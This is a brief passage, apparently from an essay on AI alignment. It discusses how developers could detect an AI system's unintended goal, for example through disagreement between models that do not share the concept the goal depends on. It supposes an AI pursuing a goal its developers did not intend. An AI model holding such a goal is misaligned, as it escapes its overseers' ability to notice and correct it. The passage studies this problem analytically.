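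The distinction also affects how easily developers could notice an unintended goal. If the goal depended on a concept that only one system had, other models might disagree with that system's choices, which would give developers a warning they wouldn't get if the models shared the concept. Developers who lacked the concept might also have to learn it from the models before they could write training examples that rule out the goal.
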